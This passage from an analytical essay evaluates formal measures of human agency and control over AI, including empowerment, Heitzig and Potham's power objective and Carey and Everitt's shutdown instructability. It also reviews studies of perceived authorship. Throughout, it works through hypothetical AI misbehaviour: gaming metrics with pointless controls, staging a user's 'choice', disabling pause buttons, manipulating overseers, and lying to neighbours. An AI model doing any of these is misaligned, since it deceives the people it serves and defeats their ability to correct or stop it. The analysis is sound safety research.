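Empowerment handles SHORTLIST fairly well, because the score falls below the 6 bits Mara would have had if she could have picked any of the sixty-four towns. But it gives WHIM and APPROVAL CLICK the same score as ORDER. Effective empowerment corrects the score for APPROVAL CLICK to zero, since a click that always comes carries no information. However, Mara would also score zero if she read every plan carefully and found nothing wrong.

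Effective empowerment is also a full bit in MIND READING, although what Mara says there has no effect. Her words match the outcome because both follow from her wishes, and mutual information counts the match. Holding her wishes fixed would remove this match, but it would also reduce ORDER to zero, because once we know what Mara wants in ORDER, her decision adds no information.

The trouble with WHIM gets worse with more buttons. Suppose a panel has 1,024 buttons, and each lights up a different pattern on a wall. Choosing which one to press gives log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a free choice between two lives, such as staying near her father or starting again in another town.

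Suppose an AI maximises value to Mara plus her empowerment in bits, and can provide either the panel or the choice but not both. It could install the panel and choose the wrong life for her. This would add 9 bits of empowerment and take away 5 units of value, a net gain of 4.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her use a board of seven switches. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other robot freezes the switches but lets her reach any of the goals. She can set off for one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never, which makes 13 histories,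 or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would choose the board, where she can't achieve anything she wants. Adding more switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

The measure could count only the effects a person knows about. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the world works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from what the agent believes. In WHIM, Mara thinks her shoe makes no difference, so her subjective empowerment is 0. In STANDING OVERRIDE it is 1, because she wrongly believes she could stay. Taking the lower of the two figures gives 0 in both cases, but it doesn't change the result for the panel, because Mara knows what the buttons do.

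The panel adds nothing to effective empowerment if Mara never touches it. The AI could still raise the measure by attaching pointless effects to things she already does unpredictably, such as which chair she sits in or which mug she takes. Ten such choices, each as unpredictable as a coin toss and each controlling its own light on the wall, would add 10 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine a measure that does refer to goals, called goal revelation. It is the mutual information between what a person wants and what then happens, so the panel and WHIM both score 0 if her button presses and shoes are unrelated to her wishes. But the measure doesn't require her to get what she wants. Suppose an AI moves Mara whenever she wants to stay and keeps her at home whenever she wants to move. An observer could still work out her wish from the result, so goal revelation is 1 bit, the same as in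 ORDER. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by measuring how likely people are to attain each of their possible goals.

### What she could do and what she did

Even without pointless buttons, empowerment would not show who authored a past event. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it depends on the situation, the available actions and how the world responds, not on how the agent behaves. The way of acting that reaches the maximum is used only in the calculation. Salge, Glackin and Polani note in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) that an agent seeking empowerment would act differently.

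Suppose Mara can cancel her move at any time until Friday. In one version, she spends the week visiting the new town and decides to go. In the other, she forgets about it and the AI makes the decision. Her empowerment on Thursday is 1 bit in both versions, because she could still have stopped the move. Effective empowerment does use her real behaviour, but it is an average over everything she might have done. If she was always going to choose the new town, her effective empowerment is 0, even though she made the decision entirely by herself.

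Making a decision can also reduce empowerment. While Mara is still choosing among sixty-four towns, she has 6 bits, and once she has signed a lease she can't break, she has none. Signing may be her clearest act of authorship, yet an AI that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to talk her out of it. Myers and colleagues similarly warn that an assistant should not discourage people from having a child because they would then have fewer choices of holiday.

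## Objectives written to preserve human agency

Some researchers have replaced empowerment with objectives that preserve agency, meaning people's ability to choose among goals and reach them. They treat this as a separate aim from giving people what they want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew add up the value of the goals a person has left. Heitzig and Potham count the goals a person could reach if they tried. A third approach measures only whether a person can stop an AI before it does harm.

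### The value of the goals that remain

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI can do exactly what people intend and still leave them with less control over their lives, because it can change what they intend. An AI that persuaded Mara to want a move and then moved her would have met her intentions perfectly. They add that people lack biological or psychological mechanisms to protect them from losing agency, so developers need to include agency in the objective as a separate term from the start. *Position* (2024), a later version of the argument, extends it to AI systems that never lie, but claims only that agency "may need to be" optimised separately.

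Their formula works roughly as follows:

1. Forecast how valuable each goal still open to the person will be after the AI acts, and add up the values.
2. If the AI's action made a goal less valuable, multiply that goal's remaining value by a weight.
3. Add the total to the AI's ordinary reward.

The weight must be below 1 to discourage losses. Suppose it is ½, and moving and staying are each worth 5 to Mara, for a total of 10. The AI then finds her an excellent job in the new town and sells her old home. Moving is now worth 12 and staying is worth 0, so the total is 12 + ½ × 0 = 12. The AI's score has gone up even though it removed one of her two goals.

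No weight would prevent this, because the weight multiplies the goal's remaining value, which is zero. A milder action that left the goals at 8 and 3 would give the AI a lower score, 8 + ½ × 3 = 9.5. The extra penalty is largest when a goal loses a little value, and it falls to zero when the goal loses all its value.

An obvious repair is to penalise the amount lost. The last column of the table subtracts each loss a second time.

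| Value of moving and staying | Plain sum | Weight of ½ on what is left | Loss subtracted again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 and 3 | 11 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 12 and 0 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

The repaired version ranks the options correctly only if the penalty is large enough. If it subtracted 0.3 of each loss, selling the home would score 10.5 and rank first again.

Somebody also has to list the goals and forecast their values. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems will increasingly have to make these forecasts, because people can't be relied on to notice their own loss of agency. But then the AI that benefits from a high score also supplies the numbers. If it forecasts that moving will be worth 12 when the true figure is 6, it will sell the home even though this lowers the true total from 10 to 6.

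Mitelut and colleagues also simulated simple environments in which an AI recommends actions using temporal-difference learning, a method that estimates how good each action is and adjusts the estimate as results come in. They found that agency can be lost in such environments.

In an invented example, a recommender scores evenings with friends and evenings at home at 5 each. It suggests an evening at home, which the user, Mara, rates 6. It then moves its estimate for home halfway towards her rating, to 5.5. Home now scores higher than friends, so it suggests home the next night and every night after that. A year later her friends have stopped calling. Each suggestion suited her when she got it, and the score for friends is still 5 because the recommender never tested that estimate again. Simulations of this kind are good evidence that such losses are possible, but don't reliably show how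 often people suffer them.

### The goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham avoid putting values on goals. In their system, a goal is any statement about the world that could be true, such as "Mara lives near her father". They state axioms that a measure of human power should satisfy, prove which formulas satisfy them, and build an objective in layers.

The first layer is capability, which describes one person and one goal. Capability is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the probability that the person reaches the goal if she pursues it, discounted for each step of delay. If Mara has an 80% chance of reaching a goal two steps away, and the discount is 0.99 per step, her capability is 0.8 × 0.99² ≈ 0.78. The most consequential axiom is that capability depends only on how likely each course of events is, so whether Mara made the decision herself matters only if it changes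 those probabilities.

The second layer is her individual power, which is again the base-2 logarithm of the sum of her capabilities, each raised to the power ζ. The main axiom is a preference for reliability, which means her power must rise if some capability moves from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain. With ζ = 2, two goals she can attain with a probability of 50% each give her a power of −1 bit, while probabilities of 60% and 40% give −0.94 bits.

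Heitzig and Potham's main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of four outcomes at will has 2 bits of power. If a fair lottery picks the outcome whatever she does, she has −2 bits at ζ = 2, so complete control and pure chance are equally far from zero. This argument is rather weak because it needs a setting in which power can be negative. Another of their axioms rules that out by requiring every state of the world, including the present one, to count as attaining some goal.

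The table applies the formula to Mara with ζ = 2 and no discount. As in the symmetry argument, it leaves out goals that are already true, so the only goals are moving and staying. It assumes that the AI in APPROVAL CLICK has already planned a move, and that Mara is equally likely to put on either shoe first.

| Case | Capability for moving | Capability for staying | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
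| ORDER | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| APPROVAL CLICK | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| STANDING OVERRIDE | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MIND READING | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| WHIM | ½ | ½ | −1 |

SHORTLIST has sixty-four goals, one for each town. If the AI shows Mara the same pair of towns whatever she wants, she has 1 bit out of a possible 6. If the pair always includes her favourite, she has all 6.

These are good results for a forward-looking measure. WHIM comes last because an outcome that is unpredictable and ignores what Mara wants is no use to her. MIND READING ties with ORDER, provided her behaviour is defined to include the involuntary signs that the AI reads. The tie follows from the axiom about probabilities, so anyone who thinks Mara should make the decision herself must reject that axiom.

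### One person's power against another's

Many objectives add people's scores together, which lets large gains for some people make up for any loss to others. Heitzig and Potham instead define the power of a group as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power),

where the sum runs over everybody and ξ is greater than 0. The main axioms are that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, and that adding somebody with unlimited power must leave it unchanged. Low scores therefore dominate the sum.

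They prove that this protects a person's last bit. If everyone has 1 bit, no gain to k others can make up for reducing one person to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. They acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

Small values of ξ give little protection, however. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, suggests ξ = 1, which makes k equal to 1. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 3 × ½ = 1.5. If the AI takes away Mara's only choice and raises the other two people to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25. A smaller sum means more group power, so the AI would make this change. Protecting Mara's last bit against gains to a million other people would take a ξ of about 20.

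The next layer adds up group power over time. The axioms allow three kinds of formula, and Heitzig and Potham choose the one that penalises dips. Without discounting, and with the remaining parameters set to 1, a plan that gives 2 bits in each of two periods scores 1 in total, while one that gives 4 bits and then 0 scores −0.09. Risky plans get a similar penalty.

Finally, the AI favours actions that lead to more long-term power but doesn't always take the best one. With its degree of maximisation set to 3, it is eight times as likely to take one action as another worth one bit less. Heitzig and Potham prefer this soft maximisation because their formulas will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, and full maximisation might drive those aspects to undesirable levels.

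### Menus, confirmations and buttons

Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in a few simple situations. In one of them it decides how many options to show. People choose imperfectly, and in their model a person with rationality β is e^β times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. Every extra option is another goal she could attain, but it also makes her more likely to pick the wrong one. The best number of options is about

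(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6.4, so the AI would show about six towns. Mara would then have a 60% chance of picking the town she wanted. Her power would be 1.09 bits, compared with 0.63 if the AI showed two towns and −0.50 if it showed all sixty-four.

This is more sensible than offering as many options as possible, which is what an AI that maximised empowerment would do. But the answer depends almost entirely on two numbers the developers supply.

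| Rationality β | Reliability ζ | Best number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 19 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 64 |

An AI that thought Mara chose badly could therefore justify the two-town list in SHORTLIST, while an AI with a low ζ would show her every town. The formula also doesn't depend on which towns are on the list. It counts all goals equally, so six towns she would hate are worth as much as six she would love.

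A second result concerns how often an AI should ask for confirmation. Mara wants one of two things and sometimes gives the wrong order by mistake. The AI acts once she has given the same order k times in a row, and starts again if her answers conflict. If she makes a mistake 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, her capability is 0.89 with one order, 0.964 with two and 0.958 with three, so the AI asks for one confirmation after the first order.

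The best number of orders to require rises with her error rate and then falls. It is one at a 1% error rate, three at 20%, and one again at 49%, when her confirmations are hardly more reliable than coin tosses. However many times it asks, the AI eventually obeys, because otherwise she could never attain the goal. So, unlike an AI that maximised empowerment, it would let her sign the lease.

The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. That is plausible for a slip of the finger. In APPROVAL CLICK, though, Mara would approve the plan the second time for the same reason as the first, so a confirmation screen would raise her score in the model without improving her decision.

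The AI would also bind itself to a policy in advance if it could. Suppose Mara has a button for cancelling the move but thinks the AI might ignore it. She may never rely on the button, even if the AI would always have obeyed. A binding promise lets her count on the button when she plans, so she can attain more goals. The AI therefore has a reason to give up the power to override her, as Pettit's account of freedom requires, but only to the extent that her doubts affect her behaviour.

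Heitzig and Potham also ask whether the AI would let itself be switched off. In their example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because whether the AI is paused counts among the things she might want, and a button that destroys the AI adds another bit. Pausing the AI lowers her power by 10 bits until the pause ends, and destroying it does so permanently. They calculate that the AI would leave the pause button working if it expected her to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven. It would disable the destroy button unless she was very unlikely to use it.

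The figure of one in eleven appears too high. The calculation behind it raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the paper's definition of long-term power puts the bits in an exponent. Under that definition, with ξ and the parameter for dips both set to 1, each step without a pause button carries a penalty of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With the button, the penalty is half that while the AI is active but 512 times that while it is paused. The button is then worth having only if the AI is paused on fewer than about one step in a thousand.

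Even after the correction, the more useful the AI is, the less willing it is to let people pause it, and this willingness falls more steeply than before. An AI whose help was worth 3 bits would accept a pause on about one step in seven. The off-switch game had the same weakness for an AI that knew a person's preferences well.

Heitzig and Potham expect other behaviour that they haven't analysed formally. They think the AI would usually share resources equally, follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and hesitate to give people the means to harm themselves or others. They also think it might accidentally gain power for itself, for example by doing research that only it could understand.

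The AI might also mislead people about each other. Suppose Mara and her neighbour would both benefit from sharing the cost of a van, but each expects the other to back out. The AI could tell each of them that the other has already paid. If both then pay, each can attain more goals, and the AI's score rises. Heitzig and Potham doubt whether this should count as undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's power. They suggest that a penalty for false beliefs could discourage it. The problem is clearer for a measure of authorship, because Mara would be acting on a reason that the AI invented.

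### Choosing the goals and modelling the person

The developers must supply a list of goals Mara might have, a model of how she would behave for each goal, and values for seven parameters. Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate models and goal sets could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to break the system.

The AI's choice can depend on how finely the list divides goals. If "stay" is one entry and "move" is split into fifteen, one for each street in the new town, an AI that can offer Mara only one of the two would give her 0 bits of power by letting her stay and 3.9 by letting her choose a street, so it would move her. The list also determines whether she keeps a pause button. If no goal on it involves pausing the AI, the button adds nothing to her power and could only interrupt the AI's help, so in the example above the AI would disable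 it.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that people could manipulate the list of goals, and suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal so that nobody has to choose which to include. But pointless controls would then inflate this measure, as they do empowerment, because every pattern of lights on a wall would count as a goal. At β = 2, ten independent light switches would add 6.3 bits, ten times as much as a free choice between two towns.

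They also suggest replacing the equal count with weights that reflect what the AI has learned about a person's goals. Irrelevant switches would then count for almost nothing, but the objective would also protect Mara less as the AI learned more. If the AI were 95% sure that she wanted to move, it would lose only 0.07 bits by installing a standing override against staying.

The result depends just as much on the model of her behaviour. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume that a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses imperfectly among the options she sees. Suppose the AI has planned a move, and Mara habitually approves whatever appears on the screen but always decides correctly when she reads a plan. If she acts out of habit 90% of the time, her capability for staying is 0.1 and her power is 0.01 bits. If she does so 10% of the time, her power is 0.86 bits. The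 screen and the plan are the same in both cases, so an AI could get most of the available credit for APPROVAL CLICK just by assuming that she reads carefully.

That version also assumes that people expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they assume this to encourage the AI to make commitments, "not for realism". They limit the error this causes by using the assumption only to predict how people will act, and using the AI's real policy to calculate whether those people succeed. Even so, if Mara trusts the AI, the model will predict the wrong actions and so get her power wrong.

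They plan to test the approach in larger environments. Until then, the case for it rests on the axioms and on examples small enough to solve by hand or with a short program. One of their alternatives would rely less on the approach. The AI would help its user in the ordinary way, but could take only actions that didn't reduce people's expected long-term power below its present level.

### Whether a person can stop the AI

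Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set a less demanding standard. In their model, an AI makes a decision, a person may then ask it to shut down, and the AI decides whether to comply. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking as long as possible. It could steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new window when he does.

They say that a person is in control, in a sense they call shutdown instructability, if three conditions hold:

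- Obedience: if the person asks the AI to shut down, it certainly does.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, letting the AI continue would be worse for her on average than stopping it.
- Caution: shutting the AI down would leave her no worse off, on average, than some neutral level, which they set at 0.

Together these conditions guarantee that the AI does her no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks it to stop and it does, so the overall result is at least as good as always stopping. Always stopping has a value of at least 0 by the third condition.

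Caution is needed because an AI could otherwise make itself indispensable. Suppose Mara's assistant has taken over her accounts, and shutting it down would leave her at −5. If its service then deteriorates until she is at −4, a vigilant Mara will still keep it running, and the AI can be perfectly obedient because she never orders it to shut down. Heitzig and Potham's objective doesn't rule out this dependence by itself. To discourage it, they propose having the AI plan as though it might break down or turn against people at any time.

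Carey and Everitt contrast this kind of control with shutdown alignment, which requires only that the AI stop whenever it should, with or without an order. One of their chatbots manipulates the user into saying the opposite of what he wants and then does the opposite of what he says. It always stops when it should, so it is shutdown aligned, but it is neither obedient nor respectful. MIND READING is similar, since the AI gets the result right but ignores the instruction.

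They show what is wrong with such an AI by asking what would happen if the person's values changed. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would leave him at −1, whereas shutting it down would have left him at 0. Their main theorem covers changes in a person's values and behaviour that don't make her less vigilant. An AI is obedient and keeps her vigilant if and only if, after any such change, it would still leave her at least as well off as shutting it down would. This gives a reason to want obedience even from an AI that already knows what people want.

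If we treat Mara's decision to stay as the order to stop, the AI in STANDING OVERRIDE fails the definition of obedience. Obedience depends on what would happen if somebody set her decision to "stay", and the AI would move her anyway. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, which requires only that the AI never in fact disobeys. If Mara was always going to decide to move, the AI meets that requirement, because she never gives the order it would have disobeyed. The weak version follows Frankfurt in ignoring an override that never operates, while the strong version follows Pettit in counting it.

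Control of this kind is a much weaker condition than authorship. In SHORTLIST, an AI that hid sixty-two towns from Mara could meet every condition if she could call off the search and was better off with it than without it. An AI that did nothing would also meet them. Carey and Everitt point out that their definition permits some manipulation, as long as the AI does enough good to make up for it. For example, the AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

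They also show that three existing methods don't reliably produce this kind of control. Two of them remove the AI's incentive to influence whether it receives a shutdown order. In a counterexample, an AI trained this way still manipulates its overseer because it is rewarded for the manipulation itself. It obeys every order it receives, but the overseer doesn't give some of the orders she should, and her utility is −¼, lower than if she had shut the AI down.

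The third method is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI learns what a person wants while trying to provide it. The off-switch game developed from this approach. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulation by the AI changes how some people report their preferences but not how others do. An AI that thinks it knows which kind of person it is dealing with manipulates her and corrects for the distortion it expects. Her utility is slightly more than ⅔ if the AI is right about her and −⅔ if it is wrong. It would have been ⅔ in either case if the AI had done as she said without manipulating her.

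Carey and Everitt's own method lets the AI maximise any reward, provided that it meets the three conditions. This works by definition whenever some policy meets them, and the AI can't trade away the person's control for more reward. But checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing the person's true values, and Carey and Everitt concede that developers who knew those could build an AI to maximise them directly. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person to keep them vigilant, or rewarding the AI for actions with small or reversible effects to keep it cautious. However, none of these can guarantee vigilance with certainty, which their theorem requires.

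Obedience is the only condition that doesn't depend on Mara's values, but it requires a definition of shutting down. Cutting the power is enough for a chatbot, but it could be dangerous for an AI that runs an electricity network and would be useless against one that had already passed its work to other agents. If Mara's assistant has already hired movers and given notice on her flat, switching it off won't cancel the move.

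## What people report and what judges decide

Every measure so far requires a model of what would have happened if something had been different, and several also require knowing what Mara wants. Asking somebody takes much less work, because nobody has to write down equations first. Mara could rate how far the move was her own doing, onlookers could rate it after hearing the story, or a language model could rate it after reading her conversations with the AI.

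### The feeling of having done something

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an event through one's own action the sense of agency. Two main theories explain where it comes from. In one, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with what you then perceive, so a lamp that lights up exactly when you press the switch feels like your doing. In the other, people use whatever evidence they have to infer that they caused something, much as they would infer that someone else did. The two theories are compatible, and both processes may contribute.

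The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued for the second theory in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999). They proposed that people feel they willed an event if a matching thought came just before it and no other cause was apparent. To test the timing, they sat each of 51 students beside a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two moved a computer mouse together around a screen full of small pictures and stopped every half minute or so. On some trials, the partner heard an instruction through headphones to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" at about the same time, then rated the stop from 0 (I allowed it to happen) to 100 (I intended it).

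The partner caused these stops, but the students' ratings still averaged about 52. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. The study was small, and a rating near the middle could mean that the students were unsure. But the timing of a word probably wouldn't matter if people could directly perceive what they had caused.

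An AI rewarded for Mara's ratings of her own control could arrange all three of Wegner and Wheatley's conditions. It could pick a town, mention it in passing, show her a flat there soon afterwards, and keep quiet about its own role. Suppose this staged choice is worth 10 to her and she rates her control at 0.6. If she really chose for herself, she would rate her control at 0.9 but make a slightly worse choice, worth 9. An AI that maximizes value plus λ times her rating would stage the choice unless λ is above 3.3. If the measure correctly gave the staged choice 0 and the real one 1, any λ above 1 would be enough for the AI to let her choose.

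### Writers who misjudge their share

How much authorship people report also depends on whether they are asked about their sense of ownership or about the byline. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, of personalised texts generated by a language model. Participants tended not to feel that they owned or had written the texts, but they also tended not to name the AI as an author in public. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

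In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) compared perceived authorship with the text itself. They asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with a chatbot available. After each exchange with the chatbot, the writers rated their confidence that they could finish the essay alone and their trust in the chatbot. At the end, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt like the author and how much control they had had.

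To estimate actual authorship, Park and colleagues removed from the chatbot's replies whatever the writer had already said. They then measured how much of the remaining material appeared in the essay, matching both identical three-word sequences and similar meaning.

On average, confidence fell by 0.12 points per exchange and trust rose by 0.11. The researchers compared 171 writers whose confidence stayed stable, 83 who lost at least two points, and 33 who lost confidence and then regained it. Writers who lost confidence used more of the chatbot's material than the stable group and felt less like authors, so their ratings were consistent with their text. Those who regained confidence also felt less ownership than the stable group, but didn't use significantly more of the chatbot's material. Either their earlier doubts affected their ratings, or the group was too small to detect a difference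 in the text.

Agreement between group averages doesn't show that individuals judge their own authorship accurately. If half the writers overrated it by two points and the other half underrated it by two, the average would be exactly right.

Comparing texts also can't show who decided what the essay should do. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* by using a language model to trace a task's requirements back to the person or the AI. If the task is to plan a day in New York, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. They count both a requirement's direct source and any earlier remark that prompted it, such as a question from the AI.

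Across 638 real conversations, people did 75–89% of the goal-setting, and the AI did nearly all of the execution. The AI contributed a larger share of the specific requirements than of the goal-setting. In chatbot conversations, it introduced 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

Kim and colleagues then had ten people plan a trip with an AI, rate their own and the AI's contributions from 1 to 5, look at the analysis, and rate the contributions again. Nine said the analysis showed them something they hadn't noticed. One participant agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

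| Contribution | Average size of the change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Own execution | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| AI's execution | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Own goal-setting | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| AI's goal-setting | 1.6 | −0.4 |

These people had overrated how much of the work they did themselves. Their views about who set the goals also changed a lot, but in both directions, and on average they gave the AI slightly less credit than before. This is weak evidence because there were only ten participants, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on the screen may have influenced the second ratings.

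The AI's share of the details also depends on how vague the user's instructions are. In simulations where one language model played the user, the assistant introduced 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the user was encouraged to give vague instructions. If Mara tells her assistant only that she'd like to live somewhere quieter, it has to decide what "quieter" means, and she may later remember the definition as her own.

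There is some evidence for that kind of mistake. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a research workshop, cites work by Zindulka and colleagues in which people often failed to remember whether content had come from them or from an AI. Accuracy fell most when people had done some of the steps and the AI the others, which is also when a measure of authorship would be most useful.

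### How observers divide causation and blame

Onlookers can't be misled by their own sense of agency, because they took no part in the event. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which a user and an AI both helped hack some bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100. In some versions the two swapped roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking.

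| What happens in the story | Causation: person | Causation: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, person carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

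The first row resembles ORDER. Observers attributed most of the causation to the person who made the decision, even though the AI did the hacking. When only one party chose to hack, observers rated that party higher, whether it was the person or the AI. When one ordered the hacking and the other knowingly carried it out, they rated the person higher in either role.

These judgements don't match the degree of responsibility. In the first version, the theft depends on both the order and its execution, so both parties have degree 1. Participants seemed to recognise this, because they gave similar answers for both parties when asked how likely the theft would have been without each one. They still rated the person 20 points higher for causation and 40 points higher for blame.

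Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness fits the second version better, because a user who only asked for money had little reason to expect a theft. But it can't easily explain why a person who carries out the order gets 87 for blame and an AI that does the same gets 47. Their formula uses the agent's beliefs, alternatives and costs, so it would assign both the same blame unless refusing was harder for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants assumed an AI has less freedom to depart from its instructions.

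The second and third rows are a concern for a measure of authorship. Ratings of the person hardly changed when the AI chose the goal as well as the method, although the goal is the part of a decision that people would most want to keep. This may be because participants were rating a theft, which the person hadn't chosen in either version. Experiments about good outcomes, such as a successful move, might give different results.

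The ratings also depended on how many characters were in the story. Adding a developer who had neglected safety testing lowered the user's ratings but had little effect on the AI's. In the version where the user only asked for money, describing the AI as two components (a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out) cut his causation rating from 51 to 25, even though his actions were the same. The language model still got 69 and the tool 78.

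An AI rewarded for how much observers credit Mara could therefore increase its reward by describing itself as a single tool that follows detailed instructions. The user's rating in the table rises from 51 to 82 if the story says that he specified the method. The assistant in APPROVAL CLICK could get the same increase by having Mara paste its plan back to it as an order, because readers of the record would then see her telling it exactly what to do.

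People may also judge a human and an AI by different standards. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people sixteen simulated car journeys in which a driver with an AI assistant arrives late for work. The driver knows which roads are closed, and the AI has data on where the traffic is. At some point the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, and the driver decides. Participants then rated how responsible the driver and the AI each were for the delay.

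The researchers predicted the driver's rating from the probability of arriving on time if she had made the other choice, and from how likely she was to make that choice given what she knew. The first quantity resembles choice dependence, and the second takes account of her beliefs, as measures of blame do. Together they predicted the average ratings well, with a correlation of 0.83 across the sixteen journeys, compared with 0.38 for the time she spent driving. For the AI, time at the wheel predicted the ratings better than the researchers' counterfactual model did, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64, although the AI's ratings didn't vary much.

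A more direct test used pairs of journeys with identical routes, decisions and delays. In one journey of each pair, the other choice of driver would have got them to work on time, and in the second it would have made no difference. Participants rated the driver 6.5 points more responsible when her choice mattered, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so the true effect could be zero.

The good fit for the driver also describes the average more than the individual participants. Of six models of the driver's responsibility, the full model did best overall but was the best predictor for only three of the 50 participants. The simple model based on time at the wheel was the best for 21. An observer who goes by time at the wheel would give the AI most of ORDER, since the AI does nearly all the work.

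Observers who agree on the facts can still disagree about credit. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review two students' conversations with a chatbot about an assignment. Using the contribution analysis, both identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student a mark of 0 while the other left the same student's mark at 100.

### Language models that read the transcript

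A language model can judge far more conversations than people can and apply the same instructions to all of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's models to look for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

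Anthropic illustrates the three dimensions with the example of someone thinking of leaving her job. Claude might give her a false idea of which other jobs would suit her. It might lead her to put pay or job titles ahead of the creative work she cares about more. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out her real reasons for applying, and she might send it unchanged.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment:

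1. A small, fast model discarded conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims.
2. A more capable model rated the rest on each dimension as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion counts as severe for beliefs, for example, and a user who hands over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe for actions.
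3. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model looked for signs that the harm had really happened, such as a user who expressed regret at having sent a message that Claude wrote.

| Dimension | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations on each dimension. At least moderate potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Users usually asked for what Claude gave them, which was a verdict on whether they were in the wrong or a complete script for what to say. The second column of rates is probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

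The rates depend on the judge's accuracy. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels. A judge that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe". Small errors also matter because the events are rare. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless conversation in a thousand as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a higher rate than any in the table. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture and shouldn't be read as a precise estimate.

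Someone can also lack authorship without being disempowered under this definition. In MIND READING, the AI ignores Mara's decision, but she isn't disempowered because her beliefs are accurate, her values are her own, and what the AI does on her behalf fits those values. In STANDING OVERRIDE, the override never operates and nobody mentions it, so the conversation would be word for word the same as in ORDER. No judge, however capable, could distinguish those two cases from the transcript.

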